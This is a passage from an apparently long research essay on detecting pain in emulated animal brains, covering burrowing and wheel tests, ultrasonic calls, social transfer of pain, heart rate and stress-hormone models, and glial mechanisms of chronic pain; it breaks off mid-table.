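A barren habitat can also suppress behavior directly. Live rodents burrow less after being housed on a bare grid floor. An emulated mouse that had spent weeks in an empty virtual box might sit still when given pellets, whether or not it was injured. A researcher would then see no decline after an injury and might wrongly conclude that the injury was painless. To check for this, the researcher could house one copy of the mouse with pellets, nest material and a shelter for several simulated days and keep another in the empty box. If only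 the first copy began to burrow, the empty box would be unsuitable for pain tests and possibly bad for the mouse.

In Shepherd and colleagues' experiment, the effect of nerve injury on burrowing disappeared when mice took the test every day. An emulated brain could avoid this problem if it were restored before each test to its state before the first one.

### Running and other substitutes

Voluntary wheel running is the most practical substitute for burrowing, since a wheel is a single rigid object on an axle and is simple to simulate. But an emulated mouse may not use the wheel. Live mice with their heads clamped had to learn to run through virtual rooms for water, and if an emulated mouse were rewarded for every turn of the wheel, it would be running for the reward and the activity would no longer be optional.

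Running is also a poor measure of pain after a leg injury, because weakness would reduce it as much as pain would. Abdominal pain would be a better test case. Running can also change the pain itself. *Voluntary wheel exercise reduces pain behavior by modulating neuroinflammation in neuropathic pain* describes experiments in which rats that had used wheels for six weeks before a nerve injury were less sensitive to touch afterward. A researcher could test whether this happens in an emulation by giving one injured copy a free wheel and another a locked one, then comparing their responses to touch.

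A programmer could also simplify digging by making a pellet disappear whenever the mouse scrapes at the tube. This would avoid simulating most of the physics, but the mouse would not feel the pellets shift or see them pile up behind it, and those sensations may help make digging rewarding. An emulated macaque would need different activities, such as searching for hidden food, because macaques don't burrow or build nests.

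Researchers should first validate any substitute for burrowing in live animals. They could give mice both a wheel and a tube of pellets, then compare running and burrowing after surgery, with and without a painkiller. Running would be a reasonable replacement if it fell and recovered along with burrowing and the painkiller restored both. The experiment should include mice that are sedated, frightened or ill but not in pain, to find out how often each measure wrongly indicates pain. To test simplified digging, researchers could give live mice a device that removes a pellet each time they scrape at it.

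The emulated mouse should behave like the original before anyone injures it. If the live mouse ran 5 kilometers a night and its uninjured copy runs 200 meters, the researcher should fix the copy or its habitat before using running to test for pain.

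## Calls and social responses to pain

A mouse in pain may squeak, and it and its cage mates may treat each other differently. A researcher can record squeaks from a mouse that lives alone, but a change in social behavior takes at least two animals, and the uninjured one may change as much as the one in pain. An emulated mouse alone in a virtual habitat could therefore call but could not show most of the social signs.

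### Squeaks and ultrasonic calls

Rats and mice often squeak when something suddenly hurts them. They also make ultrasonic calls, which are too high for people to hear. In adult rats, ultrasonic calls at about 22 kilohertz (kHz) usually accompany danger or distress, and calls at about 50 kHz usually accompany friendly contact or the expectation of a reward.

The evidence conflicts on whether the 22-kHz calls reveal pain that reflex tests miss, as scientists had hoped they would. Formalin increased these calls in some experiments and had no effect on them in others. Wallace and colleagues recorded ultrasonic calls from rats only when the animals first entered the test chamber. The rats made none after an injury, even though they had become sensitive to touch and heat. Williams and colleagues snipped the tails or notched the ears of young mice, and 65 percent made no ultrasonic call. All but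 one of the mice that did also squeaked audibly, so an ultrasonic detector added little to ordinary listening.

Rats' 22-kHz calls are not specific to pain. *Relaying Aversive Ultrasonic Alarm Calls Depends on Previous Experience* notes that rats make them when they meet a predator or feel anxious. Some frightened rats also make long calls at around 44 kHz. Software that sorts calls by pitch alone would classify these as signs of pleasure.

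Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What do ultrasound vocalizations really mean in rats*, recorded unprompted calls for half an hour from rats with one of five kinds of pain, including pain from formalin injections and nerve injuries, with eight rats in each group. Rats in pain generally made fewer calls than uninjured rats, in both frequency bands. Numbing the paw with lidocaine before an irritant injection kept calls at their normal level, and gabapentin or the antidepressant amitriptyline restored them after nerve injury. The drugs did not change calling in uninjured rats, so pain is a reasonable explanation for the drop in calls. But uninjured rats called most in their first five minutes in the chamber, so the injured rats may have called less because they were less interested in a new place.

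Rats with joint pain seem to make fewer unprompted calls but more calls when an experimenter provokes them. According to the review *Techniques for assessing knee joint pain in arthritis*, rats with an inflamed knee call more often and for longer when someone squeezes the joint. An emulated rat with an inflamed knee might therefore squeal when something pressed the knee but otherwise be unusually quiet. A researcher who counted only unprompted 22-kHz calls could wrongly conclude that the rat was not in pain.

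### Calls that outlast the shock

The neuroscientist George Borszcz distinguished the calls a rat makes during a shock from vocalization afterdischarges, which continue after the shock ends. Circuits in the medulla, in the lower brainstem, organize the calls during the shock, while afterdischarges depend on the limbic forebrain, which includes the amygdala. *Mice Lacking Serotonin 2C Receptors Have increased Affective Responses to Aversive Stimuli* applies this distinction to mice given footshocks of 0.04 to 1.6 milliamperes. Mice without the receptor differed from normal mice mainly in the calls linked to emotion.

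Afterdischarges, the calls that continue after a shock ends, are better evidence of pain than squeaks during the shock, because a brainstem without a forebrain should not produce them. They may still reflect fear as well as pain. In *Fear Extinction-Based Inter-Individual and Sex Differences in Pain-Related Vocalizations and Anxiety-like Behaviors*, researchers squeezed the hind paws of rats for ten seconds. Rats called more if they had been slow to lose a learned fear, although their withdrawal reflexes were no different.

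A researcher could copy the emulation, silence the copy's amygdala, and repeat the shock. The afterdischarges should shrink while the calls during the shock continue. If the afterdischarges did not change, they might come from a modeling error, such as brainstem neurons that take too long to stop firing.

### A virtual larynx

A rat squeaks by pushing air between its vocal folds, making them vibrate. It makes ultrasonic calls by forcing a jet of air through a narrow gap in the larynx, which produces a whistle. To make these sounds the same way, a virtual rat would need lungs that can build up pressure, muscles to push the air out and a larynx that can narrow. It would also need a breathing rhythm, since rodents call mainly while breathing out. Neither the whole-body mouse nor the MIMIC-MJX rat has lungs or a larynx.

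Simulating the sound wave of a rat's call would take a lot of computation, because a 50-kHz whistle goes through 750 cycles in the 15 milliseconds between updates of Eon's virtual fly. A method that needs less computation is to measure in live rats how air pressure and the shape of the larynx determine pitch and loudness, then use a formula to calculate the call directly.

A researcher could also read the commands without a virtual larynx. The motor neurons for the larynx are in the nucleus ambiguus, in the medulla, so a brain-only emulation could include them. The motor neurons for the breathing muscles are in the spinal cord, but the medullary neurons that drive them would be present. A call should appear as a command to narrow the larynx together with a command to breathe out forcefully. Neither command alone is enough to identify a call, because the larynx also moves during swallowing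 and ordinary breathing.

Pitch would be hard to work out from these commands, so a researcher might not be able to tell a squeak from an ultrasonic call. Borszcz's distinction requires only knowing when calls start and stop, so it is more practical for an emulation than the distinction between 22-kHz and 50-kHz calls. The modeler would still have to supply the signals the brain normally gets from the lungs and blood. Without them, the breathing rhythm might be abnormal and the length of the calls would mean little.

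### Mice beside a cage mate in pain

In *Social Modulation of Pain as Evidence for Empathy in Mice*, Langford, Crager and colleagues (2006) injected mice with dilute acetic acid and counted how often they writhed. Some mice were alone in a clear cylinder, and others were in pairs in which one or both mice had received the acid. Mice writhed more beside a writhing partner than they did alone, but only if the two were cage mates. The effect developed over two to three weeks of living together. Cage mates also writhed at the same time more often than expected by chance.

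To find out how the mice detected each other's pain, Langford and colleagues blocked touch, sight, smell and hearing in turn. Only an opaque barrier abolished the effect. (The treatment that removed the sense of smell may have spared the detection of pheromones.)

Uninjected mice that watched a cage mate writhe from an acid injection became quicker to pull away from heat, by about as much as mice that had received the acid, so they were not simply copying what they saw. A partner in less pain could also reduce the response. Mice given 5 percent formalin licked their paws less beside a cage mate given only 1 percent. Langford and colleagues call this empathy in a limited sense that doesn't require a mouse to understand or care about what its partner feels. The main consequence for pain testing is that the same injury can produce different scores depending on which animals the injured one can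 see and which can see it.

### Hypersensitivity without an injury

Mice can also become more sensitive because of mice they cannot touch. In *Social transfer of pain in mice*, Smith, Hostetler and colleagues (2016) kept mice in individual cages in a shared room. Some mice drank alcohol and went without it for a day each week, which made their paws more sensitive to von Frey filaments. By the third week, the force needed to make a mouse withdraw its paw had fallen by 68 percent in these mice and by 62 percent in bystanders that drank only water. It did not change in water-drinking mice kept in a separate room.

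Bystanders also became more sensitive when some of the other mice had an inflamed paw or were in morphine withdrawal. Used bedding from the affected mice was enough to sensitize mice in a different room within 24 hours, but bedding from normal mice had no effect. Bystanders' anxiety and stress hormones did not rise, and strangers were as susceptible as familiar mice.

The unaffected controls lived in a different room, so noise or some other local difference could have contributed. The bedding experiment and the repetition with several causes make this unlikely to explain everything. *Behavioral Voluntary and Social Bioassays* also reports transfer between rats, finding that healthy rats living with rats that had bone cancer became more sensitive to touch but not to heat.

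Sight mattered in Langford's experiment, and smell mattered in Smith's. *Validating Rat Model of Empathy for Pain* suggests that sight matters more during brief encounters and that other senses matter when an animal can't see its companion well.

The spread of pain hypersensitivity between mice depends partly on the anterior cingulate cortex. In *Anterior Cingulate Cortex Contributes to Alcohol Withdrawal-Induced and Socially Transferred Hyperalgesia*, Smith, Walcott and colleagues (2017) reversed the hypersensitivity in both the mice in alcohol withdrawal and the bystanders by silencing neurons there, but silencing the primary somatosensory cortex did not reverse it.

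*I Feel Your Pain* (Sukel, 2021) describes a faster form of pain transfer between mice, which Monique Smith, Robert Malenka and colleagues reported that year. After an hour with a cage mate that had an inflamed paw, a healthy mouse was hypersensitive in both hind paws for about four hours. It also avoided a warm floor that control mice did not avoid, so the change was not confined to reflexes. Blocking the connection from the anterior cingulate cortex to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, weakened the transfer of pain but not of fear. Relief could also spread, as mice with inflamed paws became less sensitive after time with inflamed mice that had received morphine.

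An uninjured control animal can therefore look injured. Laboratories have to keep odors from spreading between groups, and *Midbrain glutamatergic circuit mechanism of resilience to socially transferred allodynia* recommends filtering the air and cleaning the test room. Separate virtual habitats would prevent this contamination.

### Seeking company

Pain may also change how much an animal wants company. In the three-chamber test, a mouse can spend time near another mouse under a wire cup or near an empty cup. *Subtype-Specific Roles of Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neurons in Pain-Induced Social Deficits* (2026) reports that nerve injury and inflammation both reduced the preference for company, with seven or eight mice per group. Sheahan and colleagues found no change in social interaction after either, but they used a particularly sociable strain, which could have hidden an effect.

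The three-chamber test is sensitive to small changes in procedure. *Beyond the three-chamber test* (Jabarin, Netser and Wagner, 2022) cites an experiment in which healthy mice showed no preference for company if they had explored only the middle chamber beforehand. An emulated mouse that ignored its neighbor might be in pain, or it might not recognize the neighbor as a mouse. As with burrowing, the researcher would need a baseline from before the injury.

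### The scent of male experimenters

Robert Sorge, Jeffrey Mogil and colleagues reported in 2014 that mice and rats show less pain when a man is in the room. Their grimace scores were about 36 percent lower than when a woman or nobody was present. A T-shirt worn by a man and bedding from unfamiliar male animals of several species had the same effect. Scientific American's *Male researchers stress out rodents* adds that male cage mates were an exception.

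A reduction of that size could affect treatment. One published guideline recommends considering a painkiller for rats that score above 0.67, and a rat that would otherwise score 1.0 would score 0.64. McGill University, where the group worked, reports that the effect fades with time, so a man can wait in the room before testing.

The scent raised stress hormones, and stress can suppress nociceptive signals through the brain's descending controls. So the animals may have been in less pain, not just hiding it. Mice have reasons to hide pain from predators and rivals, but an IASP essay suggests that showing it may sometimes help, because female mice approach others in pain.

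An emulation that includes a spinal cord could help researchers tell whether a mouse feels less pain or is hiding it. They would simulate an injury with and without the scent and compare the signals sent from the dorsal horn to the brain. If the scent reduced both those signals and the grimacing, the descending controls would be a likely cause. If it reduced only the grimacing, the mouse might be hiding its pain, although the scent could also have reduced the pain within the brain.

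### Monkeys and their observers

A macaque with a sore limb may sit upright and look alert while a person stands at its cage, then slump when the person leaves. A remote camera reduces this problem, and in an emulation the researcher can observe through a virtual camera that the macaque cannot see. However, a macaque copied from a laboratory animal would remember people, and a virtual room that looked like its old one might be enough to make it cautious.

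Macaques spend much of their time grooming one another or sitting close together. A macaque in pain may groom less or sit apart, and its companions may approach it more or less often. Controlled evidence linking these changes to pain is much scarcer than the evidence from rodents. Illness, a quarrel or a change in rank could have the same effects. A researcher should record who starts and ends each contact, because the partner may have caused a drop in grooming. If a painkiller restored the pair's usual pattern of contact, pain would be a more likely cause.

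### An animal alone

An emulated animal in a silent, odorless world could still withdraw a paw, guard it, grimace, learn to avoid a place and squeal when hurt, if it had the necessary parts. Its unprompted calls are harder to predict. In a study by Yu and colleagues, uninjured rats called about as much alone as in pairs, but rats that Jourdan and colleagues tested alone made no ultrasonic calls.

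Keeping an emulated animal alone removes some sources of error, such as male scent and sensitization by an injured neighbor. But rats, mice and macaques are social animals, and isolation may distress them. If an emulated mouse seems distressed, researchers should check whether company or ordinary background odors reduce the distress before attributing it to pain.

### Ways to add company

| Company | What it can provide | Main weakness |
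|---|---|---|
| Recorded cues | Calls, images or odor signals from live animals | They don't respond to the emulated animal |
| Scripted animal | A visible body that moves and makes simple responses | The emulated animal may not accept it as one of its kind |
| Second emulation | Two-way contact, including grooming and huddling | It may suffer too |

Recorded cues are probably enough to test the transfer of hypersensitivity, since used bedding transfers it to live mice. Researchers have not identified the chemicals responsible, so a programmer can't just add the right odor. Instead, researchers could record activity in a live mouse's olfactory system as it smells the bedding, then feed that activity into the emulation. The same procedure with clean bedding would be a useful control.

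In a version of Langford's experiment, a scripted animal could replay the movements of a writhing mouse. Because the script would not respond to the emulated mouse, any synchrony beyond chance would have to come from the emulated mouse responding to the script. The script should be based on a cage mate of the mouse that was copied, since strangers had no such effect, but the emulated mouse might still need the cage mate's scent to recognize the scripted animal.

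Only a second emulation could provide realistic grooming or huddling, but adding one to each test would double the number of animals that might suffer, from four to eight in the four-group painkiller test. Even an uninjured companion might suffer, because contact with the injured animal could make it hypersensitive. Two copies of the same mouse would also be an unnatural pair, with identical scents and memories.

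Emulating a second animal as a companion is therefore hard to justify when researchers could answer the question with recorded cues or a scripted animal. If they do emulate a companion, they should check it for pain as carefully as the injured animal and end the test if either shows signs of severe pain.

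## Heart rate, stress hormones and inflammation

Heart rate, stress hormones and other bodily measures can reveal pain that an animal doesn't show in its behavior. For example, an animal that hides its pain can't easily slow its heart. But these measures respond to many things besides pain, and a brain-only emulation has none of the organs involved. Leaving them out may change what a researcher can measure and, because those organs send signals back to the brain, how the emulated brain responds to an injury.

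### Bodily measures in live animals

| Measure | Usual change with pain | Time course | Other common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Rises | Seconds; can last a day after surgery | Fear, running, handling, a new cage |
| Heart rate variability | Falls | As for heart rate | The same, and some drugs |
| Blood pressure | Rises | Seconds to minutes | Fear, restraint |
| Core temperature | Rises slightly | Minutes to hours | Handling, infection, exercise |
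| Pupil size | Grows | About a second | Dim light, arousal, seeing another animal hurt |
| Corticosterone in blood | Rises | Minutes to hours | Noise, restraint, time of day |
| Corticosterone products in feces | Rise | Peak 4 to 10 hours after the event | Anything stressful in that period |
| Body weight | Falls | Days | Illness, anesthesia, drugs |
| Inflammatory markers | Rise | Hours to days | Infection, or tissue damage that doesn't hurt |

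*Assessment of post-laparotomy pain in laboratory mice by telemetric recording* (Arras, Rettich and colleagues, 2007) provides some of the best evidence that heart measures can indicate pain in mice. The researchers implanted radio transmitters in mice, waited eight weeks, then performed a minor abdominal operation. In eight mice that received no painkiller, heart rate rose and heart rate variability (the variation in the time between beats) fell for 24 hours. Observers who checked the mice's posture, coats and behavior saw no signs of pain. The mice moved about as much as before, so exercise did not explain the faster heartbeat. Either of two anti-inflammatory painkillers largely prevented the changes, although heart rate still rose in the treated mice for the first three hours.

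Factors other than pain can easily affect these measures. One of the painkillers, flunixin, reduced heart rate variability in mice that had no surgery, so the drug itself produced a supposed sign of pain. Arras and colleagues returned the mice to their old cages because exploring a new one raises the heart rate. They suspect an earlier experiment found no effect of surgery because its mice were in new cages.

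Handling can have a larger effect than surgery. Wilde, Aubdool and colleagues (2017), in *Tail‐Cuff Technique and Its Influence on Central Blood Pressure in the Mouse*, found that moving a cage across the room immediately raised the mouse's blood pressure and heart rate, and raised its core temperature by about 1 °C. Picking the mouse up raised its temperature by 1.5 to 2 °C, whereas the operation in Arras's experiment raised it by no more than about 0.5 °C. After a session in a restraint tube, heart rate and blood pressure took about an hour to recover, and temperature took about two hours. The mice did not get used to the procedure over several weeks.

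Restraint is also a problem with monkeys. *Challenges with Assessing and Treating Pain in Research Primates* (2022) reports that no physiological values specific to pain have been validated in primates, and that capturing a monkey to measure it distorts the readings. Researchers can avoid some of this distortion by measuring heart rate with a camera, or by giving marmosets a swab to chew and testing the saliva for cortisol. Cohen and Beths warn in *Grimace Scores* (2020) that the stress of restraint may also dull the pain.

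Pupil size responds quickly and in proportion to the stimulus, but it isn't specific to the animal's own pain. In *Pupillometry and brain-wide c-Fos mapping uncover multimodal mirror emotional contagion related networks* (Caldarelli, Zucca and colleagues, 2026), 32 mice received tail shocks of different strengths, and stronger shocks dilated their pupils more. Their pupils also dilated when they watched another mouse receive a shock, whether in person or on video. An upside-down video had less effect, and a scrambled one less still, so the mice were not just responding to light and movement.

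*The neurobiology of pain and facial movements in rodents* (2022) cites increases of up to 385 percent in corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rodents, when rats are in acute pain. It describes the hormone as a useful indicator only for acute pain. In farm animals, pain from castration or tail docking may last much longer than the rise in the related hormone cortisol, which usually returns to normal within two to four hours of the procedure, according to *The Neuroimmune Interface and Chronic Pain Through the Lens of Production Animals*.

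A single blood sample is hard to interpret because rats release corticosterone in roughly hourly pulses. Rankin, Walker and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing Dynamic Interactions between Ultradian Glucocorticoid Rhythmicity and Acute Stress*, reanalyzed experiments in which rats heard ten minutes of loud noise. The noise raised corticosterone much more when the hormone was already rising than when it was falling. An injury might likewise raise corticosterone much more in one rat than in another, even if it hurt them equally.

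Fecal samples smooth out the pulses and can be collected without handling the animal, but each one combines the effects of several hours of events. In *Lidocaine and bupivacaine as part of multimodal pain management*, corticosterone products in mouse feces peaked six hours after abdominal surgery, but overall they were no higher than in mice that had only anesthesia. Some groups provided few samples, so the study could have missed a real difference. Painkillers can also distort the measurement. In *Impact of Opioid and Nonopioid Drugs on Postsurgical Pain Management*, levels were nearly normal by the third day after surgery in rats given saline, but stayed high until about the ninth in rats given buprenorphine. If these levels were taken as a measure of pain, the opioid would wrongly appear to have prolonged it. Buprenorphine can also cause weight loss, which could seem to confirm that mistake.

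Inflammatory markers, such as cytokines (the immune system's signaling proteins), are less directly related to pain. They show that tissue is damaged or infected. Numbing the area would stop the pain but leave the markers. An anti-inflammatory painkiller can't show whether a marker reflects pain or only inflammation, because the drug reduces both.

### Reading commands to missing organs

For most of these measures, a researcher studying a brain-only emulation could read only the outgoing command. The table shows where to look.

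| Measure | Outgoing command in the brain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate and its variability | Neurons in the nucleus ambiguus that slow the heart, and neurons in the rostral ventrolateral medulla that speed it up through the spinal cord | Heart, spinal cord and signals from the arteries |
| Blood pressure | The rostral ventrolateral medulla | Blood vessels, heart and spinal cord |
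| Core temperature | Neurons in the medulla that control heat production and blood flow to the skin | Fat, muscle and skin |
| Pupil size | Midbrain neurons that constrict the pupil | The eye, and the spinal neurons that widen the pupil |
| Corticosterone | Neurons in the hypothalamus that release corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH) | Pituitary and adrenal glands |
| Body weight | No single command, though choices about eating may be readable | Gut, fat and metabolism |
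| Inflammatory markers | No command that corresponds to a particular marker | The immune system |

The last two measures are unavailable without separate models of metabolism and immunity. Experimenters could calibrate the others with the method suggested for the facial motor nucleus, recording from these neurons in live mice while transmitters measure heart rate, blood pressure and temperature. The recordings should also cover running, fear and handling. A fixed conversion from neural firing to these measures may not be accurate enough. *Locus coeruleus spiking differently correlates with S1 cortex activity and pupil diameter* (Yang, Bari and colleagues, 2021) found that the locus coeruleus fired before the pupil dilated, but that the relation between the two changed within seconds during a single trial.

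Even with perfect calibration, the measure wouldn't distinguish pain from fear. *Modulation of physiological reflexes by pain* (Szabadi, 2012) reports that noxious signals reach the locus coeruleus both directly and through the amygdala, which is also involved in fear. In *Identification of a novel perifornical-hypothalamic-area-projecting serotonergic system*, researchers stimulated neurons in one part of the hypothalamus in rats. Heart rate and blood pressure rose, and the rats froze with bulging eyes and then ran, which looks more like panic than pain.

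The cause of a racing heart is easier to identify in an emulation because nobody has to handle the mouse, which can itself raise heart rate. The researcher could also block the nociceptive signals in one of two injured copies, as in the burrowing test. If the command to speed up the heart weakened only in that copy, the injury was probably causing it, though this would still be evidence only of nociception.

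The missing organs can also distort the commands. Pressure sensors in the arteries fire less when blood pressure falls, so an emulated brainstem that received nothing from them might respond as if blood pressure had collapsed and command the heart to race. Part of the normal variation in heart rate follows breathing, so an emulation that didn't breathe normally could have low heart rate variability without being in pain. The modeler should supply realistic resting signals from the arteries and lungs before using the commands as signs of pain.

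### The heart's effect on the brain

Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, tested whether a fast heartbeat can itself make a mouse anxious. They used a virus to make the heart muscle of mice sensitive to light, then fitted the mice with vests that shone a small light through the chest. The flashes drove the heart at 900 beats a minute for half a second in every two seconds.

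The mice did not avoid the side of a chamber where they were paced, so the pacing was not unpleasant in itself. Pacing also didn't change their responses on a hot plate. But the paced mice were more cautious in risky places, spending less time on the exposed arms of a raised maze and in the middle of an open arena.

A third test resembled the trade-off tests used to study pain. Thirsty mice pressed a lever for water, and pacing made no difference as long as pressing was safe. When one press in ten brought a mild shock instead of water, the paced mice pressed less, and three of the eight did not finish the session. Unpaced mice slowed down only when 30 percent of presses brought a shock.

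Pacing the heart activated the posterior insula, among other regions. When Hsueh and colleagues silenced the posterior insula during pacing, all six mice finished the session that included shocks, compared with one of six paced mice in which it remained active. Silencing it in unpaced mice did not make them bolder, so the silencing seems to have blocked the effect of the heartbeat rather than anxiety in general.

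The pacing was artificial, and 900 beats a minute is faster than a mouse's heart normally beats. Pacing at 660 beats a minute, within the normal range, had no effect, and the hot-plate result is evidence against a simple effect on pain. The experiment shows that signals from the heart can change how a mouse weighs a reward against a shock, but not how much an ordinary increase in heart rate would matter. If an emulated mouse had no heart, it might cross a hot floor for milk more readily than the original mouse, and a researcher might underestimate its pain.

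### Inflammation and the brain

The brain also receives signals about inflammation. The vagus nerve connects the brainstem with the heart, lungs and gut, and many of its fibers carry information toward the brain. *Neural representation of cytokines by vagal sensory neurons* (2025) explains that these fibers have receptors for cytokines and carry cytokine-specific signals to the nucleus tractus solitarius, a relay in the brainstem. Cutting the nerve disrupts the body's responses to cytokines.

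Signals also travel the other way. According to *A body–brain circuit that regulates body inflammatory responses* (2024), cytokines activate a circuit through which the brain adjusts inflammation. Researchers had already shown that electrically stimulating the vagus nerve could protect animals from shock caused by high levels of one inflammatory cytokine. The nerve is also involved in the effects of sickness, which include fever, raised corticosterone, greater sensitivity to pain, and less interest in food and company.

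Leaving out this exchange could produce errors in either direction. An emulated mouse with a simulated paw inflammation but no cytokine signals might be less sensitive than a live mouse, and might keep eating and seeking company as usual. But if a modeler attached an inflamed paw whose chemistry the brain could not influence, the inflammation might last too long and keep the nociceptors too sensitive. If the emulation could feel pain, it would then be in more pain than the live animal. The effects of immune cells inside the nervous system would add to this uncertainty.

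Nobody knows which of these errors would be larger, or whether the missing signals from the heart, hormones and immune system would offset one another. Zanichelli and colleagues note that connecting an emulation to a body requires converting hormones and other body-wide signals into a form the model can use, but they leave open which biological details are necessary. A researcher could run copies of an emulated mouse with low, normal and high levels of each signal. If the mouse's choices barely changed with the level of a signal, leaving that signal out would matter less for that test.

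### A model of the stress-hormone loop

A modeler could add a small model of the organ instead of supplying fixed signals. The stress-hormone system is a good candidate because physiologists have reduced it to a few equations. The hypothalamus releases the hormone CRH, which makes the pituitary gland release ACTH into the blood. ACTH makes the adrenal glands produce corticosterone, which suppresses the release of more ACTH.

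*Origin of ultradian pulsatility in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis* (Walker, Terry and Lightman, 2010) describes a model whose three variables are the levels of ACTH, corticosterone and the pituitary receptors through which corticosterone acts. The modeler sets the level of CRH as an input. The pituitary stores ACTH and can release it at once, but the adrenal glands must make corticosterone before releasing it, so the model includes a delay of roughly 10 to 15 minutes.

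Lombard, Upton and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of ultradian pulsatility and stress responses in the human hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis*, use a simpler version for people, without the receptor variable:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \Phi\,\frac{K_c^{m}}{K_c^{m} + C(t-\tau)^{m}} - \gamma_a A$$

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \alpha\,\frac{A^{n}}{K_a^{n} + A^{n}} - \gamma_c C$$

*A* is the level of ACTH, *C* is the level of cortisol (the human counterpart of corticosterone) and Φ is the drive from CRH. The last term in each equation is the rate at which the body clears the hormone. Cortisol suppresses ACTH release, and the fraction in the first equation is how much release remains. *K*~c~ is the cortisol level that halves the release, and *m* sets how sharply the release falls as cortisol rises. In the second equation, α is the adrenal glands' maximum rate of cortisol production, while *K*~a~ and *n* describe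 how strongly the glands respond to ACTH. The pituitary responds to cortisol after a delay τ, which is about 22 minutes for the average person in the study.

Suppose *m* is 4. If the earlier cortisol level was half of *K*~c~, the fraction is 1 / (1 + 1/16), or 94 percent, and if it was twice *K*~c~, the fraction is 1 / (1 + 16), or 6 percent. If cortisol climbs from the lower level to the higher one in 22 minutes, the pituitary is still releasing ACTH at 94 percent when it should have almost stopped, so cortisol overshoots. By the time the pituitary cuts its release to 6 percent, cortisol may already be falling. It then falls too far, and repeated overshooting produces pulses.

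In Walker's model, a constant, intermediate level of CRH produces hormone pulses about an hour apart, close to the 47 to 55 minutes measured in rats. Low or high CRH produces steady hormone levels. *The Origin of Glucocorticoid Hormone Oscillations* later reported that a constant infusion of CRH produced pulses in live rats, as the model predicted. The review *Dynamics of ACTH and Cortisol Secretion and Implications for Disease* adds that very low doses produced no detectable activity and very high doses disrupted the pulses.

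Researchers still disagree about what causes the pulses. *Modeling pulsativity in the hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal hormonal axis* (Churilov and Milton, 2022) proposes a model in which the pituitary releases ACTH in bursts, and the pulses continue even with no delay. Both kinds of model respond similarly to daily changes in CRH, so a modeler could not tell which is right by matching a normal day's hormone levels.

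### What adding the loop would restore

A programmer could connect the model to an emulated mouse by letting the firing of the mouse's CRH neurons set Φ. The model would then calculate a corticosterone level that the researcher could read at any moment without taking blood. Injured and uninjured copies should start at the same point in a pulse, or the timing effect that Rankin and colleagues describe could look like a difference in pain. Walker's model uses arbitrary hormone units, so someone would have to calibrate it with recordings from mice.

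The calculated corticosterone would affect the emulated brain only if the modeler added its effects there. Walker and Lombard both leave out the hormone's feedback on the hypothalamus. Rankin and colleagues consider this reasonable for an unstressed animal, but point out that the larger amounts released under stress can quickly affect the hypothalamus. A test for pain is likely to involve such amounts. Corticosterone also changes which genes neurons use, sometimes for hours, and an emulation that represents only firing and synapses has no genes. The modeler would have to approximate these changes, for example by gradually altering how easily certain neurons fire.

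With those additions, the loop could restore the hourly and daily rhythm of corticosterone and some of the lasting effects of stress on the brain. It would not restore the heartbeat, adrenaline or the vagus nerve's signals about inflammation. Lombard and colleagues note that surgery can affect the adrenal glands directly through inflammation and the sympathetic nerves, while in their model stress acts only through CRH. Simulated surgery could therefore produce too little corticosterone even if the emulated brain responded exactly as the original would.

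## Chronic pain and the role of glia

An injury can leave an animal in pain long after the tissue has healed. One cause is central sensitization, a lasting increase in how strongly neurons in the spinal cord and brain respond to nociceptive input, or even to a light touch. Much of this change depends on immune cells and on glia, the non-neuronal cells of the nervous system. Most emulation plans concentrate on neurons and synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the importance of glia as one of the field's unresolved questions. An emulated mouse without glia might react normally to a burn but never develop the lasting pain that a nerve injury causes in a live mouse.

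### From nerve injury to weaker inhibition

The best-studied route to central sensitization begins with microglia, the resident immune cells of the brain and spinal cord:

1. Damaged sensory neurons release substances in the dorsal horn that activate microglia.
2. The microglia make more of a receptor called P2X4, which responds to the signaling molecule ATP.
3. ATP acting on these receptors causes the microglia to release BDNF, a growth factor.
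4. BDNF reduces the amount of KCC2, a pump that removes chloride, in the neurons of lamina I.
5. Chloride builds up in those neurons, and the inhibitory transmitters GABA and glycine become less effective.

In *P2X4 receptors induced in spinal microglia gate tactile allodynia after nerve injury*, Tsuda and colleagues (2003) reversed allodynia in nerve-injured animals by blocking P2X4 receptors in the spinal cord. The same treatment did not change uninjured animals' responses to acute pain. According to the review *P2X4 receptors and neuropathic pain* (2013), Tsuda and colleagues found that nerve injury increased these receptors only in microglia. When they stimulated the P2X4 receptors on microglia and injected the cells into the spinal fluid of normal rats, the rats developed allodynia.

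The review *Ionic Plasticity* (2022) describes the later steps, which Coull and colleagues identified. In 2003, they found that nerve injury reduced KCC2 in lamina I, and that blocking KCC2 or reducing its production lowered nociceptive thresholds in uninjured rats. They later traced the loss of KCC2 to BDNF from microglia. *Neuropathic pain; what we know and what we should do about it* (2023) reports that blocking BDNF's receptor reversed both the pain behavior and the chloride shift.

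Inflammation may reduce KCC2 without microglia. *Sensory neuronal P2RX4 receptors controls BDNF signaling in inflammatory pain* (2018) reports that KCC2 fell within a day of paw inflammation, with little microglial activation, and suggests that sensory neurons supplied the BDNF. An emulation without glia could therefore reproduce some sensitization after inflammation if it included sensory neurons, BDNF and KCC2.

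### The chloride reversal potential

When GABA or glycine opens chloride channels, the neuron's voltage moves toward the chloride reversal potential, the voltage at which no net chloride flows. At body temperature it is

$$E_{\text{Cl}} = 26.7 \times \ln\frac{[\text{Cl}]_{\text{inside}}}{[\text{Cl}]_{\text{outside}}} \text{ mV}$$

With 120 millimolar (mM) chloride outside the neuron and 6 mM inside, chloride's reversal potential is 26.7 × ln(0.05), or about −80 mV. If the concentration inside rises to 15 mM, the reversal potential becomes 26.7 × ln(0.125), or about −55 mV. In a neuron resting at −65 mV, opening chloride channels would lower the voltage with 6 mM inside and raise it toward the firing threshold with 15 mM.

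Open chloride channels can still inhibit a neuron in another way, called shunting. They make the membrane leakier, so an excitatory input changes the voltage less. Prescott, Sejnowski and De Koninck (2006), in *Reduction of anion reversal potential subverts the inhibitory control of firing rate*, simulated a lamina I neuron to find out whether shunting could preserve inhibition. The table gives their results, with the chloride concentration that the equation implies for each voltage. (They modeled the reversal potential for all the negative ions that pass through the channels, which are mostly chloride.)

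| Reversal potential | Chloride inside | Effect of inhibitory input on firing |
|---|---|---|
| −70 mV | 9 mM | Normal reduction |
| −60 mV | 13 mM | Smaller reduction |
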